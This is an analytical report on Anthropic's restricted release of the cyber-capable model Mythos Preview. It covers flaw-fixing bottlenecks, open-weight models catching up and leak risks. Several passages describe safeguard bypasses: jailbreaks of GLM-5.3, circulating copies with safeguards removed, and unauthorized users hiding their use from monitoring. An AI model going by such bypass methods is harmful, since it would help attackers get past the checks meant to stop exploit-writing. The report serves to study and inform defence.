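Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets makers who are close to a fix ask for 14 more days. Some flaws in critical infrastructure will take longer still, and for those Anthropic says it will agree on a timetable with the maker.

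Anthropic argues that two assumptions behind the old deadlines no longer hold: that people would write fixes at human speed, and that two finders were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic says it is seeing more flaws that someone else has also found. If an attacker may find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for three months leaves users unknowingly exposed.

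However, a shorter deadline doesn't give software makers more people to write fixes. In November, Anthropic still hadn't published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, even though its old deadlines for them had passed. It gave the makers another 30 days. The extension was probably sensible, since publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to every attacker, but the missed deadlines suggest that many makers will struggle to meet a 30-day deadline.

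### Why Anthropic expects defenders to gain

Anthropic's case for releasing the model to defenders first relies partly on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers did, but point out that fuzzers are now an essential tool for defenders. Projects such as OSS-Fuzz run them on important open-source software.

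They expect language models to follow the same path. Attackers could benefit first if developers release the models carelessly. In the long run, defenders should benefit more, because they can find and fix flaws in new code before anyone else sees it.

This is plausible for companies that are still writing the software, but less reassuring about the transition. A fuzzer only finds crashes, and an attacker still needs the skill to turn a crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview can often do both, so less-skilled attackers could gain much more from early access to such a model than they did from fuzzers.

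### What the partners found

By 22 May, after about a month of work, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which helps run a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

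Mozilla came closest to completing the whole process. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla writes Firefox itself, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to act on the reports, and most copies of the browser update automatically.

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it chose many from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws was now the hard part, and that it would gradually move its support towards those steps.

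The 10,000 flaws the partners found are the programme's biggest result, but outsiders can't check that figure, and neither of these updates gives a total for how many had been fixed. The security expert Schneier, responding to the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that makers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to take its data on trust.

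### How many flaws have makers fixed?

The best public figures come from a separate effort in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the count from May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
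| Flaws that reviewers confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found. By November the share was 1.7%. This figure understates the effort's progress, because nobody had checked or reported most of the possible flaws. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported.

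Even the 12% figure is somewhat unfair to maintainers, since many of the reports were recent. The 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May are a better test, because maintainers had more than five months to respond. If all 629 fixes were for flaws in that group, maintainers would have fixed 39% of them. The true share is probably lower, since some of the fixes must be for later reports. But Anthropic may have missed some fixes, and it sent 1,129 of the early reports without checking them first, so some may not have been real flaws.

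VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports far fewer fixes. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, counted 217 in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. The ledger gained only 15 fixes in the two months to November, so he concludes that fixes have stalled.

The ledger may be out of date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when Anthropic's headline count was 421, and noted that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk. The headline count then rose by 208 in the same two months. Fixes therefore probably haven't stalled, but the models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws in that time.

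Garrity also found that, among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Anthropic's contractors had mostly agreed with Claude's ratings in April. Maintainers know more about how people use their software, but some may play down flaws in their own work.

### Why fixing takes longer than finding

Checking the findings was the first bottleneck. By November, security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. They judged 94% of the reviewed flaws to be real, but this includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainer doesn't intend to fix.

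Anthropic has started to pass more of the checking to maintainers. It sent them 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside review, in some cases because they had asked for everything. In October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers who sign up. Maintainers get the findings sooner this way, but they have to work out which ones are real.

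Anthropic's vulnerability reports can take maintainers a lot of work to assess. By early November, the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, had published 34 of them. According to VulnCheck, they decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. People have examined curl's code closely for years, so easily found flaws may be rarer there than in most projects.

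Writing the fixes is also slow, because many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to write fixes. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. This average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which would leave out the slowest ones.

Companies that fix their own code can patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks before Anthropic's May update, companies using its Claude Security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use. By the time of the update, open-source maintainers had fixed only 97 of the flaws from Anthropic's own scan. The comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws may differ in severity. But it suggests that who receives a report can matter more than which model found the flaw,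 and that defenders can find and fix many flaws without a restricted model.

### Which step limits the gain?

A simple formula shows how losses at each step add up:

share of exposure closed = share of flaws found × share of those fixed × share of systems that install the fixes

As a hypothetical example, suppose defenders find 60% of the flaws, software makers fix 70% of those, and 80% of systems install the fixes. The head start then removes about 34% of the exposure (0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.336), leaving about two-thirds of it even though each step went fairly well.

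| Invented case | Found | Fixed | Installed | Exposure closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 70% | 80% | 34% |
| Defenders find every flaw | 100% | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Makers fix every flaw that defenders find | 60% | 100% | 80% | 48% |
| Every system installs the fixes | 60% | 70% | 100% | 42% |
| Defenders find more than makers can handle | 90% | 10% | 80% | 7% |

At the starting point, finding flaws is the weakest step, so perfecting it helps more than perfecting any other step. A better model for finding flaws would make almost no difference in the last case, because fixing is the weakest step there. If there are 1,000 flaws and makers have time to fix 90, they will fix 90 whether defenders find 600 or 900. The extra findings help only if they include worse flaws, which makers can then fix first.

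Anthropic's scan of open-source software looks most like the last case. Nobody knows what share of the existing flaws the scan has found, but maintainers have fixed only a small fraction of those Anthropic reported.

Anthropic's count also doesn't measure how many users have installed the fixes. The company counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainer releases a fix, and it warns that users may not have installed it. The British survey of businesses mentioned earlier suggests that installation is often slow.

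The formula also treats all flaws as equally dangerous, but fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents nothing, so the head start matters most when attackers would have found the same flaws. There is some evidence that different searchers find the same ones. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in November, up from two in September, although some may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found more than once. Garrity had also found 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them.

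Defenders can also make software safer by reducing its attack surface, the part of a program that an attacker can reach, without having to find every flaw. Removing an old feature that few people use also removes any flaws in it, including those nobody has found. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce the attack surface of 25 open-source projects, and Claude flagged 493 issues. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls this approach "the one thing that reliably works". Someone still has to make the changes, and users have to install them.

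### The cost of hurried fixes

A fix changes working software, so it can break something. This risk got a lot of attention in November 2026, when a series of failures hit American companies and agencies within six days. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists problems with Microsoft's email, several large banks, United Airlines, Apple's online services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). The Federal Aviation Administration also stopped flights nationwide.

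Most of the organisations gave ordinary explanations for their outages, such as a network upgrade, a router or a software release. The Washington Sun then reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused the outages. The report relied on three anonymous sources, according to *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026).

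Officials have publicly confirmed only part of this. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to fix such flaws. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The link to hurried fixes is therefore fairly well supported for the NSA and weaker for the banks. Even where a hurried fix caused the outage, the flaw may have been found with a public model.

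Whatever caused these particular outages, former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly makes downtime more likely if organisations aren't careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Old systems are a particular problem, and Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade computers that weren't designed to withstand modern threats.

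How quickly an organisation should install a fix depends on what an outage would cost it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installing a fix without testing it has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million outage, while waiting two weeks to test it has a 0.5% chance of letting in an attacker who does $5 million of damage. Installing the fix immediately costs $10,000 on average and waiting costs $25,000, so the organisation should install it immediately. If an outage would cost $10 million, installing the fix immediately costs $100,000 on average, so the organisation should test it first.

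A head start should make it safer to wait, because fewer attackers can find the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's new deadlines give up some of this benefit, since the company no longer expects flaws to stay secret for long.

### Has the head start prevented attacks?

In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The programme may still have prevented some attacks, but these are hard to count because prevented attacks don't produce incident reports.

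Three kinds of evidence would help:

- **Failed attempts.** Security teams might record attackers trying to use a flaw on systems that were safe only because of a fix from the programme.
- **Useless exploits.** Investigators might find that an attacker had secretly built an exploit for a flaw, but that a fix from the programme stopped it from working before the attacker could use it.
- **Fewer break-ins.** Users of software that defenders searched early might suffer fewer attacks than users of similar software that defenders searched later.

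The first two could show that the programme stopped particular attacks, but only the third could show how much difference it made overall. Comparing the partners who joined in April with those who joined in June wouldn't be a fair test, because Anthropic didn't choose them at random and attackers may target the two groups differently. A fairer test is possible with open-source software. Anthropic has more findings than it can check, so it could choose at random which of several similar projects to help first, then compare how often attackers exploited flaws in those projects and in the others.

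Anthropic's updates in May and June contain no evidence of these kinds. The May update does describe how Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a benefit of giving defenders a capable model, but it came from detecting fraud, not from fixing a software flaw before attackers found it. The case also doesn't show whether a public model could have done the same.

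The most relevant data on attacks come from VulnCheck, where Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very useful to attackers. But attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if the programme had worked well, because users would have installed the fixes first. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the 442 with equally serious flaws that other people found in similar software, and check how quickly users installed the fixes for each.

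## How soon can attackers get similar capability elsewhere?

Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released a model that attacked AISI's simulated corporate network about as well as Mythos Preview, though OpenAI's model had safeguards against misuse. Within about seven months of the announcement, people could download one model that wrote exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview and another that attacked whole networks as well as Mythos Preview's successor.

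The head start can therefore end at two different points. When a comparable model goes on general sale, any customer can pay for it, but an attacker has to get past the safeguards and leaves the developer a record of their requests. When a comparable model is free to download, neither obstacle remains. In both cases

head start = date attackers can use a comparable model − date defenders got theirs

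so its length depends heavily on whether a model with safeguards counts as one that attackers can use.

### A rival within weeks

In April Anthropic estimated that another AI company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks.

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the April version of Mythos Preview. The two models were also close on AISI's six longest puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. But the newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range twice as often, so GPT-5.5's performance is closer to that of the version Anthropic announced than to that of the later one.

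Only vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, so a high test score doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from the model. Defenders probably kept their head start over less-skilled attackers, but it now depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as on Anthropic's choice of partners.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

AISI's July study of open-weight models used a simple method:

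1. AISI gave open-weight models and older closed models the same tests.
2. It looked for the closed model whose results were most like those of each open-weight model.
3. It counted the months between the two models' release dates.

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

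The gap was larger on the range "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits the best open-weight model better than the others. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the strongest closed models even when it came out.

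CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, and compared its overall capabilities to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By these comparisons, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber skills and six months behind overall.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run:

| What AISI paid for | Closed model | Open-weight model |
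|---|---|---|
| One full-length attempt at a range | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One full-length attempt at a range | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices. A low price can partly make up for a lack of skill, because an attacker can afford to fail more often. For the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt had a hypothetical 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.99^71 ≈ 0.51). This holds only if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. Those conditions are more likely when the attacker targets many badly monitored companies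 than when they target one with a good security team.

AISI warns that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adjust its set-up to get the best out of them. It also considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has only a few ranges. When a model gets stuck on a range, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

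The study's biggest limitation was that the open-weight models matched closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so AISI couldn't say whether later open-weight models would repeat the jump those two had made. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026.

### Why a wide gap can be a short delay

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and found it was the best open-weight model so far but well behind the leading American models. They had switched off the American models' main safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

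| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, with credit for partial progress | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The two institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it access. AISI had reached much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, although Mythos Preview succeeded more often.

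Kimi K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, an American model from February, five months earlier. Opus 4.6 had also failed to exploit any of the 41 flaws fully, and had averaged 16 steps on the range. The gap in scores, zero full exploits against 20, was wide because American models had improved so much in April. It could close just as suddenly if an open-weight model made the same jump.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another reason for the gap. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's public model Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Fable's safeguards block advanced attack requests, so its answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about writing exploits. If that's right, safeguards slow down rival developers as well as attackers. However, this explanation rests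 on an unproven accusation, and Moonshot greatly improved the model's cyber skills over the next three months.

### The first downloadable match for exploit writing

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It gave the model to vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, but acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model once the weights were public (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

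Anthropic then tested how well GLM-5.3 could write exploits. The model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

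Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to describe Z.ai's free model, GLM-5.3, as dangerous. But CAISI had already tested GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic was also admitting that its own restriction no longer kept this skill from attackers.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the method, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Copies of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed already circulate online, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026).

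An attacker may not need the full model. Le Fil IA also reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 in Anthropic's tests.

When a smaller or cheaper model repeats what a restricted one did, the result is weaker evidence of similar capability if the model had more help. ExploitBench, for example, specifies which flaw to exploit. A model that does well with that help may be unable to find a new flaw in millions of lines of code, which Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's own searches. The help is more realistic for N-days, because an attacker can often learn where the flaw is from the published fix. The results for open-weight models are therefore better evidence of a threat to organisations that install updates slowly than of a coming increase in zero-days.

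### Moonshot holds back some of its model's skill

On 24 October Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking skills before releasing the weights. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after its initial learning from text.

As this training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related training data and to security tasks the model practised on. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

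Moonshot then compared the version it released with a similar one that had kept the security material. In Moonshot's internal test, the model receives a recently disclosed flaw in software such as Linux, the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts. The version with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that solves about four-fifths of such tasks is still very capable. General coding skill seems to provide much of what a model needs to write exploits, so a developer probably can't remove the ability to write exploits without damaging the model's general coding skill.

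AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A rule like this limits how much an open-weight release adds to existing cyber capability, but it lets open-weight models improve as closed models improve. It also treats a closed model with safeguards as if attackers could already use it.

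### The first downloadable match for whole attacks

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported an independent test on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted model Anthropic released in June. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level.

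One of the three was "Doing Life", the range with antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better. Neither model finished the hardest range.

AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but it ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot provides it to customers, and the model never refused. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful run cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed runs, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, an attacker who succeeded three times in ten would pay about $140 per success.

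AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, so the test is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is newer and generally does at least as well as Mythos Preview, except on "Cooling Tower", which the later version of Mythos Preview finished three times and Mythos 5 never finished. K3.1 Pro is very probably as good at attacking company networks as the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic announced in April, but it may not be as good at attacking industrial systems as the later version.

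| What people could get | First model | When | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar skill, with safeguards | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Weeks |
| Similar exploit writing, downloadable | GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | Just under five months |
| Similar attacks on networks, downloadable | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | About seven months |

Both open-weight models arrived roughly when AISI's July estimate implied they would. AISI says the gap has "broadly held" since then, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out five months after Mythos 5.

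The first Glasswing partners therefore had nearly five months before anyone could download a model that wrote exploits about as well as theirs, and the organisations that joined in June had less than three. By early November, when attackers could download a model that also matched the partners' model at carrying out whole attacks, open-source maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

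### How good were the forecasts?

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Another company would release a similar model in 6 to 18 months | OpenAI did so within weeks |
| Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor | April | Open-weight models would catch up in about 6 months | They took about 5 months for exploit writing and 7 for network attacks |
| Anthropic | 2 June | Many other companies would have similar models in 6 to 12 months | At least three did within about 5 months |
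| Five Eyes cyber agencies | 22 June | Months, not years | Correct, but vague |

Stamos's estimate in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* came closest. In April, Anthropic expected similar capability to take longer to appear elsewhere than it did. Its June forecast can't be judged yet, because "many" could mean more than three companies and the 12 months don't end until June 2027. But Anthropic also warned in June that other companies might release such models without safeguards against misuse, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later.

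The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* interprets this as a forecast that the public would have advanced AI hacking capabilities within the year, whatever AI companies did to restrict them. It also notes that the agencies cited no secret evidence.

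An organisation that relied on Anthropic's April estimate might have planned on having at least six months before any rival appeared. Such forecasts are more useful if they specify the skill, the test and whether a model with safeguards counts, because in 2026 the answer ranged from weeks to seven months depending on those details.

### Does the lag still protect anyone?

By June, some commentators already thought the restriction had become pointless. Uren (2026) argued this in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, soon after GLM-5.2 came out. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe similarly wanted the debate to move on from keeping the best models away from attackers.

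This argument was premature for less-skilled attackers. GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", and a novice, unlike an expert, couldn't take over where it got stuck. In July, mtslive argued in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that Mythos was much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands but would add far less for a state with hundreds of hacking experts. By November the argument was much stronger, because K3.1 Pro could sometimes finish a whole attack without an expert.

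An attacker who downloads a model also needs hardware that can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. A novice would probably have to pay a company to run a model of that size, and the company could monitor its customers or ban them. This is a weaker barrier than a developer's own controls, because several companies can offer the same open-weight model and an attacker needs only one that doesn't monitor its customers.

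In April, Lambert argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people who feared an open-weight Mythos were treating too many unknowns as settled. In October, he pointed out that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. That counts only slightly against the most alarming predictions. A month is a short time for attackers to prepare an attack and for investigators to discover it and publish a report, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. If there were still no public link in the spring of 2027, that would be stronger evidence.

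Closed models have kept improving too. If the length of task they can do doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves them able to do tasks

2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

times as long as open-weight models can. Each new restricted model can therefore give defenders another head start of a few months on the flaws that only it can find or exploit. It does nothing for a badly defended company that last season's free model can already break into.

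Anthropic co-founder Clark observes in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies control the strongest models and can block misuse on their own systems. The length of the lag now depends largely on companies outside that group. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and both Kimi models come from China, where the government proposed export controls in October on AI tools for finding software flaws. If rules like these lead Chinese developers to delay releasing their weights or to remove more of their models' hacking skills, the next lag could be longer, but the developers can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

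## Can a restricted release itself help attackers?

Sharing a model with even a few defenders creates risks, some of which the developer could avoid by keeping it in-house. Someone may leak access, published fixes may point attackers to flaws, the announcement may attract people who want the capability, and a partner's staff may misuse the model. If Anthropic had let only its own staff use Claude Mythos Preview, it could still have searched open-source software for flaws and reported them, so some of these risks, such as fixes pointing attackers to flaws, would have arisen anyway.

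### Leaked access

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly for two weeks. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

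Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the group still had access when Bloomberg's story came out. It is unclear when that access ended.

The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity work so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. If so, monitoring deterred the most dangerous use, though it hadn't stopped the access. But Anthropic referred in its statement to "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests the company may have learned of the problem from journalists. An attacker willing to risk losing the account could have done a lot in two weeks.

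David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If each of n people independently has a probability p of leaking access in a year, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person with access independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak. The chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 5,000 people and about 86% with 20,000. Each stage that gives more people access therefore makes a leak more likely, even if the new partners are as careful as the old ones.

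However, the April leak probably didn't result from sharing the model with defenders. The outsiders used a system reserved for Anthropic's vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, and the vendor's job was to evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic might have needed that work even without Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which weren't part of the programme.

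A leaked login could help a less-skilled attacker a lot, because it gives them the model that the restriction is meant to withhold. The login may also come without the safeguards that block ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for its partners. But few people can share a login before someone notices, and Anthropic can cancel it.

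Governments can also cut off access to a hosted model. In June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking the Commerce Department who could restore access to a frontier model that had become unavailable after the department intervened.

Once weights are stolen, nobody can revoke the thief's access to them. Lindner thinks that if a random online forum could get into Mythos Preview, China must have done so already. That is a guess, and the forum group had a login, which is much easier to get than the weights. But Anthropic also considered the model a likely target for well-resourced attackers. In early April it made security a company-wide priority. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

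Stealing the model's weights would mainly help states and other capable groups, at least until someone posted the weights publicly. Sharing the model with partners adds little to this risk, because partners never receive the weights and a thief could steal them from the developer even if it had shared the model with nobody.

### What a fix gives away

To fix a flaw on its customers' machines, a software maker has to send them a new version. Anyone can compare the new version with the old one for clues to where the flaw was. The fix protects people who install it but may put everyone else in more danger.

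Working out an attack from a fix used to take an expert, and AI can shorten that work. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview attacked flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Attackers can now download models that are nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

Attackers were getting faster even before Mythos Preview. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Exploits were the most common way into victims' systems, accounting for 32% of break-ins. Google's researchers compare the date of the first known attack on a flaw with the date of the fix. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average for three years:

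| Year | Average time from fix to first attack |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The average is negative because it includes attacks on zero-days. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 25 days before the fix and six flaws five days after it. The average is −7 days, even though most attacks came after the fix. So the trend could reflect faster use of fixes, more zero-days or both, and the average doesn't show how long users have to install an update.

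The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before, which is another sign of faster attacks. AI was probably not the main cause of either trend. Kutscher says the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures.

A fix can also increase the number of attackers who exploit a flaw. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before a fix existed. Three more exploited it after Microsoft released fixes. The later groups may have learned from the fix, from news of the earlier attacks, or both.

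Leaving the flaw alone is risky too, because an attacker may find it independently. Whether a fix reduces harm in the short run depends on

expected share of systems attacked = chance that attackers get an exploit × share of systems still exposed when they do

As an example with invented numbers, suppose attackers have a 30% chance of finding a flaw within a year if nobody fixes it, and publishing a fix raises their chance of getting an exploit to 50%. Suppose also that half of the remaining exposed systems install the fix each month.

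| Invented case | Chance of an exploit | Systems still exposed | Expected share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fixes the flaw | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Attackers need a month to use the fix | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Attackers need a day to use the fix | 50% | 98% | 49% |

A fix reduces harm when attackers are slow and increases it when they are fast. This is a reason to get fixes installed quickly, but not a good reason to leave flaws unfixed, since the danger from an unfixed flaw continues year after year and grows as more attackers get capable models. Firefox mostly updates itself, so Mozilla's fixes probably gave attackers much less of an opening than the same fixes would have in software that people update by hand. A company that fixes a service on its own computers doesn't need to send customers a new version.

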